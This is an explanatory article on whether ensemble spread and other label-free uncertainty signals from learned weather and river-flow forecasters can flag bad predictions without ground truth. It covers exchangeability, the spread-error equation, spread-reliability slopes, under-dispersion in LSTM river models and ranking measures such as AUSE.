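# Can a learned forecaster's own uncertainty signals flag bad predictions when no ground truth is available?

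## Forecasts, errors and warning signals

A learned forecaster is a model trained on data to predict future or unobserved states of a system, such as tomorrow's temperature, the level of a river next week, or the motion of a fluid. Its error is the gap between the prediction and the ground truth, the value that actually occurs. Nobody can compute this error at prediction time because the outcome is still unknown. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that might warn of a bad forecast without needing a label, the machine-learning term for a known correct answer. These label-free signals are computed at prediction time from the forecaster's inputs and outputs alone.

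Flood relief is one place where such a warning would be useful. In 2024 the charity GiveDirectly ran a programme in Kogi, a flood-prone state in Nigeria, to send people cash before floods reached them. According to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), staff checked the river forecasts on Google's Flood Hub every day and could begin paying a community once the forecast showed 20% of its area under water. Between 29 August and 6 October, GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people 105 US dollars each. Some used the money to move children and elders to higher ground, and others built rafts for their crops. The flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 people were paid three days later because identity checks had delayed payments in two wards.

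All 53 communities in the programme flooded that October, but on the day of each decision staff could not know whether the forecast was sound. A false alarm would have sent relief money to places that did not flood, and a missed flood would have left families without it. The charity checked the forecasts against residents' own observations of the water, which is sensible where residents are watching. Matias and Brandt (2026) report in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that Flood Hub now covers around 150 countries and more than two billion people. Most of its users have no such arrangement for checking forecasts. The question is whether the forecaster's own uncertainty signals can flag bad predictions when no ground truth is available.

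### Rollouts and the growth of error

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the model behind Flood Hub. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that keeps a running memory as it processes a sequence. It uses a year of past weather and weather forecasts for the coming week to predict the river's flow for each day up to seven days ahead. The lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes.

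Many forecasters reach longer lead times by rollout, in which they make a short forecast, feed it back in as input, and repeat. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind weather model that works this way. The model is trained only to predict the global weather twelve hours ahead, given the current state and the one twelve hours earlier. A fifteen-day forecast therefore takes thirty runs. From the third run onward, both input states are the model's own predictions, with whatever errors they contain.

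In a chaotic system those errors grow. A chaotic system can follow fixed equations with no random element at all and still be hard to predict, because two nearly identical starting states separate at a rate that is at first exponential. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, illustrate this with Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that researchers still use as a standard test. They start one run with the first variable at 20.0 and another with it at 20.1, and the two curves eventually part company. If the separation at the start is $\delta_0$, then after a time $t$ it is roughly

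$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda_1 t}$$

where $\lambda_1$, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate of very small separations. The Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda_1$, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. For Lorenz-63 the exponent is about 0.905, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 of the system's time units.

*Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) uses the same relation to estimate how long a rollout stays useful. Take the forecaster's one-step error $\varepsilon$ as the starting separation, and let $\eta$ be the largest error a user will accept. The forecast then stays valid for a time

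$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_1} \ln\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}$$

With a one-step error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives a horizon of ln 100, or about 4.6, Lyapunov times. Cutting the one-step error tenfold adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times. Noise in real measurements shortens the horizon further. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, treats one Lyapunov time as a desirable result for a chaotic system and attributes reports of ten or more to noise-free benchmarks.

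The estimate is rough because it leaves out the fresh error that each later step adds and uses an average growth rate, whereas Magri and colleagues show that the separation between two particular runs grows quite erratically. This uneven growth makes a warning signal useful. If errors grew at the same pace in every forecast, a user could trust forecasts up to a fixed lead time and ignore them afterwards. A signal has to identify the forecasts that go bad earlier than their lead time would suggest.

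### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast can be wrong because the outcome was uncertain or because the model was poor. Researchers call uncertainty in the outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty due to limited knowledge or training epistemic. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, attribute epistemic uncertainty to finite training data and an imperfect learning algorithm. They define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that is irreducible "from the perspective of a model". That qualification matters because weather follows physical laws, but a model whose input grid has points about 28 kilometres apart has no information about individual thunderclouds, so their effects are effectively random to it. Some of those effects would become predictable on a finer grid.

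In river forecasting, a burst of rain that no instrument recorded adds aleatoric uncertainty. A shortage of large floods in the training record adds epistemic uncertainty, which more years of data would reduce. Errors in measuring the river's starting state fit neither label well, because better instruments would reduce them but retraining would not.

### Where an ensemble's spread comes from

The most widely used label-free signal comes from an ensemble, which is a set of predictions for the same case. The predictions are called members, and the spread is their standard deviation. Intuitively, a wide spread is a reason to doubt the forecast. What the spread reflects depends on how the members are made to differ, and there are three common methods.

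One way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, while the data and architecture stay the same. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten LSTMs this way on 269 river catchments in western Canada. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, did the same with 29 copies of a global weather model. Each copy ends up with different weights that fit the training data about equally well. The members therefore tend to agree where the data constrain the answer and can differ where they don't, which is why researchers use the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The measure is only partial, because a fault in the shared data or architecture pushes every member the same way and the spread does not reflect that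 error.

Forecasters can also keep a single network and perturb the starting state, to represent imperfect measurement of the present. Mahesh and colleagues cite earlier findings that simple random noise produces too little spread in learned weather models, and they used bred vectors instead. In this technique from traditional forecasting, a small perturbation grows through the model and is scaled back down repeatedly, until it points along the directions where errors grow fastest. Each bred vector yields two members, one with the vector added to the starting state and one with it subtracted. Price and colleagues added extra noise to the starting states of GraphCast, an earlier weather model that always gives the same output for the same input, but the ensemble remained under-dispersed, meaning its spread was too small for the errors that occurred.

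A generative model makes ensemble members more directly, by drawing random samples from a learned probability distribution. GenCast begins each step with pure noise and refines it in stages into a weather state that could plausibly follow the previous two. Different noise produces a different trajectory, and fifty trajectories make a fifty-member ensemble. The spread then mostly represents aleatoric uncertainty, as far as the model has learned it. But all the members come from the same learned distribution, so if that distribution is wrong, adding members only estimates the wrong distribution more precisely.

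Working systems often mix these methods. Alet and colleagues combine four retrained networks with fourteen noise draws from each, for 56 members. According to NOAA (2025), the US weather agency runs a 31-member learned ensemble that uses both perturbed starting states and different sets of trained weights. Mahesh and colleagues run each of their 29 networks with 256 perturbations, for 7,424 members. Mixing covers more sources of error but makes the spread harder to interpret, because a user cannot tell from a single large spread whether the weather is unsettled or the networks are badly constrained.

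All three methods also depend on what was in the training data. A case that resembles those data is in-distribution, and a case unlike them is out-of-distribution. Gallant and Wilson trained their networks on river records from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on 2013 to 2022. The test years contain 603 catchment-days on which a river ran higher than at any time in its training record, and these serve as out-of-distribution cases. They were easy to identify afterwards from the gauge readings, but on the day the networks had only rainfall, temperature and fixed facts about the catchment, because the flow was what they had to predict.

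### Ranking, sizing and alarming

A warning signal can be used for ranking, sizing or alarming. Ranking means ordering forecasts by their likely error, for instance so that an expert can review the most doubtful ones first. Sizing means estimating how large the error is likely to be, in centimetres or degrees. Alarming means raising a warning whenever the signal passes some threshold. A signal can be good for one use and bad for another, as in this invented example of five forecasts of a river's peak level, with the errors that a gauge later measured.

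| Forecast | Ensemble spread (cm) | Actual error (cm) | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| D | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| E | 25 | 100 | 4 |

For ranking, this spread is perfect: the order of the spreads is the order of the errors. For sizing, it is four times too small throughout. (Real errors never line up this neatly. Even an ideal ensemble has a spread that matches the typical error over many similar cases, and any single error may be larger or smaller.)

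The difference can change a decision. Suppose forecast D puts the peak 40 cm below the top of a levee, and errors follow a bell curve. If the town trusts the 15 cm spread, it will put the chance of the river coming over the top at about 0.4%. If the typical error is really 60 cm, the chance is about 25%. Price and colleagues describe a standard rule, which is to prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being caught unprepared. If sandbags cost a twentieth of the damage they would prevent, the threshold is 5%, so a town that trusts the raw spread would not put them out, even though a 25% chance of flooding justifies them.

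Warning of large errors takes less information than estimating their size, but more than ranking forecasts by likely error. If the town wants a warning for every error above 50 cm and sets the alarm at a spread of 50 cm, the alarm never goes off and misses forecasts D and E. An alarm set at 12 cm flags those two and no others. The town can't work out the 12 cm threshold from the spreads alone. It needs past forecasts with known errors, and the factor of four between spread and error must still hold. If errors in an exceptional flood reach eight times the spread, a forecast with a spread of 10 cm is wrong by 80 cm and sets off no alarm.

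### Three signals, and the truth they do without

In *Generative forecasting with joint probability models*, Wyrod, Chattopadhyay and Venturi (2025) proposed three uncertainty signals that need no ground truth and come from the same model. The model is a segment forecaster, which samples several adjacent time steps jointly, whereas GenCast samples only the next one. The sampled segments whose earlier steps best match the observed history are chosen from a large pool to form a local ensemble. The ensemble's spread measures how much these segments disagree about the state to be forecast. Segment autocorrelation measures how closely the state at one step is related to the state at the next across these segments. Wasserstein drift measures the distance between two sets of samples that describe the same moment but come from successive segments. Spread can be computed for any ensemble, but autocorrelation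 and drift require a model that produces segments.

None of these signals requires ground truth at the moment of prediction, but learning what a signal's value implies about the error does require known outcomes. Wyrod and colleagues got these from simulated systems. Weather forecasters have decades of records and can check each new forecast within days. River forecasters often lack even past measurements. Nearing and colleagues note that only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have gauges, and that elsewhere there is often no way to evaluate a forecast's reliability. As a partial substitute, they trained a classifier to predict, from features such as drainage area and climate, whether their flood model would score above or below average at a given site. It was right about 73% of the time at sites outside its training data. The classifier's prediction for a site is the same every day,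 so a relief worker deciding whether to act on tonight's forecast would still need a signal that changes with the forecast.

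## When ensemble spread equals expected error

Ensemble spread changes from one forecast to the next, so it could be the signal a relief worker needs. If the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the spread gives the typical error of the ensemble mean, after a small correction for the number of members. Many researchers therefore treat a match between spread and error as the test of a reliable ensemble, though an ensemble can pass this test and still mislead its users. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) describes reliability this way and notes that working systems often fail the test because their spread is too small.

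### The truth as one more member

The main premise is that the truth is exchangeable with the members, which means that swapping the truth with any member would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Suppose a statistician receives eleven unlabelled weather maps every day, ten from an ensemble and one showing the weather that occurred. If the maps are exchangeable, she will pick out the real one only one time in eleven, even after years of study. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) notes that exchangeable members can be correlated, as long as every pair has the same correlation. For example, ten forecasts for a July day and the weather that day will all tend to be warm.

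Forecasters can make the ensemble members exchangeable with each other. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) starts one run from its unperturbed best estimate of the atmosphere, and researchers who study the spread exclude that run because it differs systematically from the others. Whether the truth is exchangeable with the members depends on how well the model represents the world, so forecasters can't ensure it by excluding runs.

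The derivation is easiest for a single forecast, and *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) sets it out. Let the members be $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the truth $y$, and suppose that all $n+1$ values are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The error of the ensemble mean $\bar{x}$ has two parts:

$$\bar{x} - y = (\bar{x} - \mu) - (y - \mu)$$

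The ensemble mean averages $n$ draws, so its distance from $\mu$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The truth is a single draw, so its distance from $\mu$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The two distances are independent and their variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x}-y)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \sigma^2 = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

A user does not know $\sigma^2$ but can estimate it from the members with the ensemble variance, which is the square of the spread:

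$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the expected value of $s^2$ exactly $\sigma^2$. Substituting it gives the spread-error equation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x}-y)^2\big] = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\big]$$

With ten members, the typical error is about 5% larger than the spread. With fifty members, it is about 1% larger.

Over a whole season the values are no longer independent, because members and truth rise and fall together. The equation still holds. Let $v$ be the variance of each value over all the days, and $c$ the covariance of any pair. The expected ensemble variance is then $v-c$, and the expected squared error is the variance of the ensemble mean, plus the variance of the truth, minus twice their covariance:

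$$\left(\frac{v}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,c\right) + v - 2c = \frac{n+1}{n}\,(v-c)$$

As Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, explain, the equation therefore needs exchangeability but not independence.

Forecasters check the equation by comparing its two sides over many past cases. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes a learned global weather model, uses the spread-skill ratio. This is the spread, multiplied by $\sqrt{(n+1)/n}$, divided by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. Exchangeability implies a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio is the usual sign of under-dispersion.

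This check requires averaging the variances before taking the square root, because the equation is about variances. If the spread is 1 on one day and 7 on the next, the root of the average variance is 5, while the average spread is 4. Gallant and Wilson point out that averaging the spreads makes an ensemble look more under-dispersed than it is. Noisy measurements have a similar effect because they add to the apparent error, so Dirkson and Buehner subtract the variance of the measurement error before making the comparison.

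### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble's spread contains no direct information about an error that all its members share. Write the error of each member as

$$x_i - y = b + \delta_i$$

where $b$ is the shared error and $\delta_i$ is an independent part with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\delta^2$. Subtracting one member from another gives

$$x_i - x_j = \delta_i - \delta_j$$

and $b$ cancels. The ensemble variance depends only on differences between members, so it is the same whatever the value of $b$.

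Suppose three members predict river levels of 104, 105 and 106 cm, and the river reaches 100 cm. The errors are 4, 5 and 6 cm, so $b$ is 5 and the independent parts are −1, 0 and 1. The ensemble variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1, so the spread is 1 cm, but the ensemble mean is off by 5 cm. A user who trusted the spread-error equation would expect a typical error of about 1.15 cm. If the members had predicted 99, 100 and 101 cm, the spread would still have been 1 cm, but the mean would have been right.

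Adding members does not help. For a fixed shared error, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x}-y)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{n}$$

With $b = 5$ and $\sigma_\delta^2 = 1$, this is 25.33 for three members and 25.001 for a thousand.

This expression equals the right-hand side of the spread-error equation only if $b^2$, averaged over many cases, equals $\sigma_\delta^2$. Even a perfect ensemble has some shared error, because the truth lies some distance from the centre of the distribution and every member's error includes that distance. The spread can indicate the likely size of this shared error only if the truth and the members are exchangeable, which means that the truth typically lies as far from the centre as a member does.

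Faults in the members' common training data or architecture add to the shared error and break the premise. So does leaving out randomness. Gallant and Wilson's river networks learned to predict a single flow for each day, with no random component, so their spread did not include the randomness in the river itself. This is one reason the errors in that study were larger than the spread.

Kühbacher and colleagues describe a case where more data would not solve the problem. They used Lorenz '96, a chaotic test system in which eight slow variables are each coupled to 32 fast ones. Their forecast models tracked only the slow variables and estimated the effect of the fast ones from a fitted curve. In one ensemble, each member used a slightly different curve consistent with the training data, but there was so much data that the curves looked identical. The actual effect of the fast variables scatters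 around the curve, and every member omitted that scatter. More data would bring the members even closer together, but they would still omit the scatter.

If the shared error is constant, a forecaster can estimate it from past forecasts and subtract it. A shared error that grows on unusual days is harder to find, and an ensemble can have one even when its average spread is exactly right.

### When spread matches error by accident

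Dirkson and Buehner break exchangeability down into three conditions that forecasters can check against past records. The conditions concern means, variances and covariances over many cases at one location and lead time, and meeting them is called being "exchangeable up to second order". Meteorologists call the means and variances climatological.

- The members and the truth have equal means, so the forecasts are not too warm or too cold overall.
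- They have equal climatological variances, so the forecasts swing as widely from day to day as the weather does.
- The covariance between two members equals the covariance between a member and the truth. If the variances are also equal, this means that a member predicts the truth as well as it predicts another member.

The gap between spread and error mixes all three. Let $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x^2$ be the mean and variance of each member, $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$ those of the truth, $C_{xx}$ the covariance between two members, and $C_{xy}$ the covariance between a member and the truth. Dirkson and Buehner show that

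$$\frac{n+1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x}-y)^2\big] = -(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2 + (\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2) - 2\,(C_{xx}-C_{xy})$$

If all three conditions hold, every term on the right is zero and spread matches error. Spread can also match error when the terms are not zero but cancel. For example, if the means are equal, an excess in the members' variance is cancelled when the covariance between members is too large by half that excess.

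A large ensemble's spread can match its expected squared error even when its members differ from the truth in variance and covary more with each other than with the truth. Suppose the ensemble has the correct mean, the truth has variance 1, and each member has variance 1.44, so the forecasts' standard deviation is 20% too large. The correlation is 0.7 between members and about 0.657 between a member and the truth. The covariance is then 1.44 × 0.7 = 1.008 between members and 1.2 × 0.657, or about 0.788, between a member and the truth. The expected ensemble variance is 1.44 × (1 − 0.7), or about 0.43, and the expected squared error is 1 + 1.008 − 2 × 0.788, also about 0.43.

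The fault appears when the forecasts are grouped by how unusual they are. If all the values are jointly Gaussian, the figures are as follows.

| Ensemble mean (distance from normal) | Average truth | Ensemble variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The forecasts exaggerate every departure from normal, and they exaggerate the largest ones most. The spread is slightly too large for the errors on ordinary days, but on the most extreme days, when a warning would matter most, the expected squared error is nearly double the ensemble variance, and the spread does not indicate this.

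A rank histogram can miss the same fault. To make one, a forecaster sorts the $n$ members of each past forecast and counts how often the truth lands in each of the $n+1$ positions among them. If the truth and the members are exchangeable, every position is equally likely, so the histogram should be flat. A U shape means the truth falls outside the ensemble too often, and forecasters usually take it as a sign of under-dispersion.

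Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each, in which the members varied twice as widely as the truth but the variance and covariance errors cancelled. Spread matched error, and the rank histogram was flat. But when the ensemble mean was far from normal, the truth usually lay among the least extreme members. The histogram did not show this because it pools all the forecasts, and the others offset these cases. Separating the forecasts by how extreme their ensemble means are reveals the problem.

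They found a similar pattern in Canada's operational Global Ensemble Prediction System, a physics-based weather model with 20 members. They compared its five-day forecasts of temperature just under a kilometre up with the weather service's analysis of what occurred, from 12 July to 12 September. Across much of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied substantially more than the analysed temperatures. The covariance between members was also too large, by about enough to offset this excess variance. After they removed the average bias, spread and error agreed within statistical uncertainty and the rank histogram was roughly flat. Yet the ensemble still overstated the chance of temperatures in the top 5%, leading to false alarms that a user relying on the usual checks would have had no reason to expect.

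Misreading the comparison can also lead forecasters to make an ensemble worse. In another simulation, the members again swung twice as widely as the truth, and the correlation was 0.9 both between members and between each member and the truth. For a large ensemble, the ensemble variance is then 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0. Halving every member's departure from normal satisfies all three conditions and reduces both quantities to 0.1. But because the variance is smaller than the error, a forecaster might conclude that the ensemble needs more spread and add random noise to the members. That would raise the ensemble variance to 1.0, so spread would match error and the rank histogram would be flat, but the members would swing even more widely than before.

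Dirkson and Buehner therefore recommend reporting the errors in mean, variance and correlation separately. Roberts and Vitart (2025), in *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in ECMWF Subseasonal Forecasts*, also check both total variance and the match between spread and error. They caution that an ensemble can meet both conditions over many cases without being perfectly reliable. Both studies used physics-based systems, but the same algebra applies to a learned forecaster's output.

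### Whether wide-spread days are the bad days

A match between average spread and average error also does not show that errors are larger on days when the spread is larger. If a year of spreads from a perfect ensemble were shuffled across days, the two averages would still match, but the spread would no longer help anyone decide which forecasts to doubt.

This is hard to test because individual errors vary considerably at any given spread. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) stresses that this is true even for perfectly reliable forecasts. If errors follow a bell curve, a day with twice the spread of another will have the larger error only about 70% of the time. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) had already noted in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread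 and error. They expected the correlation to be stronger where spread varies more from day to day, and spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small.

*A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner, 2026) reduces the scatter by averaging over groups of forecasts with similar ensemble variance. The method sorts forecasts by variance into ten equal groups and computes the average squared error in each, corrected for ensemble size. It then fits a straight line to the ten points of squared error against variance. The slope of this line, called the Spread-Reliability Slope, is 1 if squared error rises on average by one unit for each extra unit of variance, and 0 if changes in the spread don't predict changes in the error.

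They applied this to ECMWF winter forecasts from late 2015 to early 2025. They looked at the height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface, which closely follows air pressure near the ground. They used only lead times of 14 to 46 days, because spread and error both grow quickly in the first two weeks and would appear related for that reason alone.

With 50 members, the slope was 0.62 at a point in northern Europe and was also high in parts of the tropical and eastern Pacific, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in parts of eastern Canada. Removing the seasonal cycle lowered the northern European slope to 0.41. With ten members, the slope was close to zero across almost the whole hemisphere. Increasing the ensemble from 50 to 100 members raised the slope in many regions, but not in eastern Canada.

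A low slope does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong. An ensemble variance computed from a few members is a rough estimate. The group of forecasts with the largest variances will include some whose members happened to land far apart by chance, and their errors will be smaller than the spread suggests. The reverse happens in the group with the smallest variances, so the fitted line becomes flatter. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive the slope to expect from a perfectly reliable ensemble:

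$$\text{expected slope} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\operatorname{Var}(\sigma^2)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{sampling noise in } s^2)}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the true forecast variance, which changes from case to case. If the ensemble members are normally distributed, the sampling noise in one forecast's estimated variance has variance $2\sigma^4/(n-1)$. The table applies the formula to two invented places. At the first, the true variance is 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the others, and at the second it is 0.9 or 1.1.

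| Members | Expected slope, variance 0.5 or 1.5 | Expected slope, variance 0.9 or 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

All of these ensembles are perfect. The slopes at the second place are low because the weather there is almost equally uncertain every day, so most of the variation in spread is noise.

This seems to explain much of the regional variation that Rupp and colleagues found. After the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds high in the atmosphere, breaks down and the Atlantic storm track shifts, forecasts for northern Europe become more certain for weeks at a time. In eastern Canada the true uncertainty hardly changes. To check for model error, they treated one member of each ensemble as the truth, which makes the ensemble reliable by construction. The average slope over the hemisphere was 0.395, compared with 0.391 against the real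 atmosphere, although the regional slopes differed more. Spaeth and Roberts ran a similar comparison on ten-member forecasts of temperature four weeks ahead and found that the slope differed significantly from that of a perfect ensemble over only about 15% of the area.

These results are reassuring for a model developer but less helpful to someone deciding whether to believe tonight's forecast, because a spread dominated by sampling noise is a poor warning signal even if the model is excellent. Averaging can reduce the noise. Rupp and colleagues found that even ten-member ensembles became informative when the daily spread was averaged over the whole 14-to-46-day period, although the average no longer distinguished one day from the next.

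The slope also can't reveal a constant error shared by all ensemble members, because that error adds the same amount to every squared error, which raises the line without tilting it. In a large ensemble that is otherwise perfect, a shared error of 5 produces squared errors of about 26 and 29 when the ensemble variances are 1 and 4. The slope is still 1, although the errors are far larger than the spread. Spaeth and Roberts therefore describe a slope of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for perfect reliability. Using spread both to rank forecasts by expected error and to estimate the size of that error requires checking the slope and whether the average variance matches the average squared error.

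Rupp and colleagues suggest rescaling the fluctuations in ensemble variance to bring the slope to 1. Where the original slope is low, this pulls each day's value towards the long-term average. However, *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) found, in forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of flow in the Brahmaputra River, that processing can make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's while removing the information in its variation. In eastern Canada, the corrected spread would be nearly the same every day, so it would give a fair idea of the typical error over a winter but would not help anyone pick out the bad forecasts.

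## Ranking errors and sizing errors in river-flow forecasts

An ensemble's spread can rank forecasts by error almost correctly while being several times too small. Gallant and Wilson found this in the ten river networks described earlier, measuring ranking and sizing separately on the same 877,729 predictions. Each prediction was for one catchment (the land that drains to a gauge) on one day.

The networks are LSTMs, like the model behind Flood Hub. They keep a running memory, here a list of 256 numbers, so snow that fell in January can affect a prediction for May. Each network received a year of daily precipitation and temperature, plus five fixed facts about the catchment, such as its area and glacier cover. It output a single number, the river's flow in millimetres per day (the day's volume of water divided by the catchment's area). One millimetre per day from 1,000 square kilometres is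 about 12 cubic metres per second.

The prediction was the average of the ten outputs. The model was about as accurate as other regional river models. In the median catchment, its squared error was a quarter of the variance of the observed flow. The weather inputs came from a reconstruction of past weather, so the test left out the weather-forecast errors that a working flood service also faces.

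### How far the errors exceed the spread

To measure sizing, Gallant and Wilson defined an under-dispersion factor (UDF) for any group of catchment-days:

$$\text{UDF} = \frac{\operatorname{SD}(y-\bar{x})}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n+1}{n}}\,\sqrt{\overline{s^2}}}$$

The numerator is the standard deviation of the group's errors. The denominator is the spread, computed from the group's average ensemble variance $\overline{s^2}$ and corrected for the number of members $n$. The UDF is the reciprocal of the spread-skill ratio, except that the standard deviation excludes the group's average error, so a constant bias does not raise the UDF. Exchangeability implies a UDF of 1. If the average variance is 0.04, the spread is 0.2 mm per day, or about 0.21 after the correction, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.84 give a UDF of 4.

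They split each catchment's days into ten equal groups by flow and pooled the matching groups across catchments, once using predicted flow and once using observed flow.

| Group of days | UDF, grouped by predicted flow | UDF, grouped by observed flow |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Fifth tenth | 3.26 | 2.23 |
| Ninth tenth | 4.37 | 2.27 |
| Highest tenth | 4.27 | 5.76 |

Errors at ordinary observed flows were about twice the corrected spread. On the days with the highest predicted flows, they were about four times the spread. The columns differ because a day is more likely to be in the top observed group if the networks underpredicted its flow, so that group includes many large errors. A user can only group days by predicted flow, and with that grouping, errors are already more than three times the spread in the middle of the range.

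The UDF was larger still for rare floods. It was 10.4 on days when the river exceeded the 99th percentile of its 1980–2005 record, and 17.9 on the 603 catchment-days above the historical maximum. These days are also selected by observed flow, which inflates the figure somewhat. But they are the days a flood service exists to forecast, and flows above the 99.9th percentile occurred 2.3 times as often in the test years as in the training years.

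Suppose that errors follow a bell curve and a forecaster uses the corrected spread to draw a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The range would actually contain the truth about 59% of the time with a UDF of 2, 30% with a UDF of 4.3, and 7% with a UDF of 18.

### Why one multiplier cannot repair the spread

If every error were four times the spread, multiplying the spread by four would correct it. Gallant and Wilson tested whether a constant multiplier like this would work. For the nine groups with the lowest predicted flow, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error's standard deviation against the logarithm of the corrected spread. A slope of 1 would mean that error and spread grow in proportion. The slope was 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.20 to 1.41 from resampling the catchments a thousand times.

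A slope of 1.30 means that the typical error grows as the spread $s$ to the power 1.3. If the forecaster multiplies every spread by a constant $c$, the ratio of error to rescaled spread is

$$\frac{a\,s^{1.3}}{c\,s} = \frac{a}{c}\,s^{0.3}$$

where $a$ is another constant. Changing $c$ moves the whole ratio up or down, but the factor $s^{0.3}$ remains. A tenfold larger spread therefore comes with a ratio about twice as large, whatever multiplier the forecaster picks. These invented figures follow the same slope:

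| Spread (mm per day) | Typical error | Error ÷ spread | Error ÷ (3 × spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Tripling the spread makes it correct in the middle row, but it is then twice the correct width on quiet days and half the correct width on the days with the largest errors.

A curved correction, such as replacing each spread $s$ by $a\,s^{1.3}$, could do better. It would correct the sizes on average without changing the ranking, because larger spreads would still map to larger values. Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on flow. Both corrections must be fitted to past errors, and extrapolating them to larger floods is risky. Gallant and Wilson left the group with the highest predicted flows out of their fit. Its UDF was 4.27, slightly below the 4.37 of the next-highest group, but its confidence interval runs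 from 3.50 to 4.99, so it is unclear whether the ratio levels off or keeps rising.

### Ranking by spread and ranking by predicted flow

Gallant and Wilson evaluated ranking with a measure from *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018). Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. Ilg and colleagues wanted networks that could mark the pixels where their own estimates were unreliable, such as those in the shadow of a moving car.

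The method is to throw away the most doubtful predictions first and watch how quickly the error of the remaining ones falls. This gives a sparsification curve. An oracle curve does the same with the predictions sorted by their actual errors, which is the best possible order and is available only afterwards. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two:

$$\text{AUSE} = \int \big(E_{\text{signal}}(f) - E_{\text{oracle}}(f)\big)\,df$$

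where $E(f)$ is the root-mean-square error that remains after removing a fraction $f$ of the predictions. Zero means a perfect ranking.

Five invented forecasts, A to E, have errors of 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 and spreads of 0.8, 1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. Ranking them by spread wrongly swaps two neighbouring pairs, putting B ahead of A and D ahead of C. The root-mean-square error of all five is 4.90, and the table shows the remaining error as a fraction of that.

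| Removed in order of spread | Error left | Removed in order of actual error | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| B | 0.99 | A | 0.64 |
| B, A | 0.44 | A, B | 0.44 |
| B, A, D | 0.46 | A, B, C | 0.32 |
| B, A, D, C | 0.20 | A, B, C, D | 0.20 |

The curves differ at two points, by about 0.36 and 0.13. Each step removes a fifth of the forecasts, so the area between the curves is 0.2 × (0.36 + 0.13), or about 0.098. Ranking B instead of A as the worst forecast adds far more to this area than swapping C and D, because A's error is so large. Making all five spreads a hundred times larger or smaller would not change their order or the AUSE, so a good AUSE doesn't show that the spreads are the right size.

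On the full set of river predictions, the spread had an AUSE of 0.071. Removing predictions at random leaves the error roughly unchanged, and the published curves imply that doing so would give an AUSE above 0.8. By this measure, the spread ranks the predictions by error very well.

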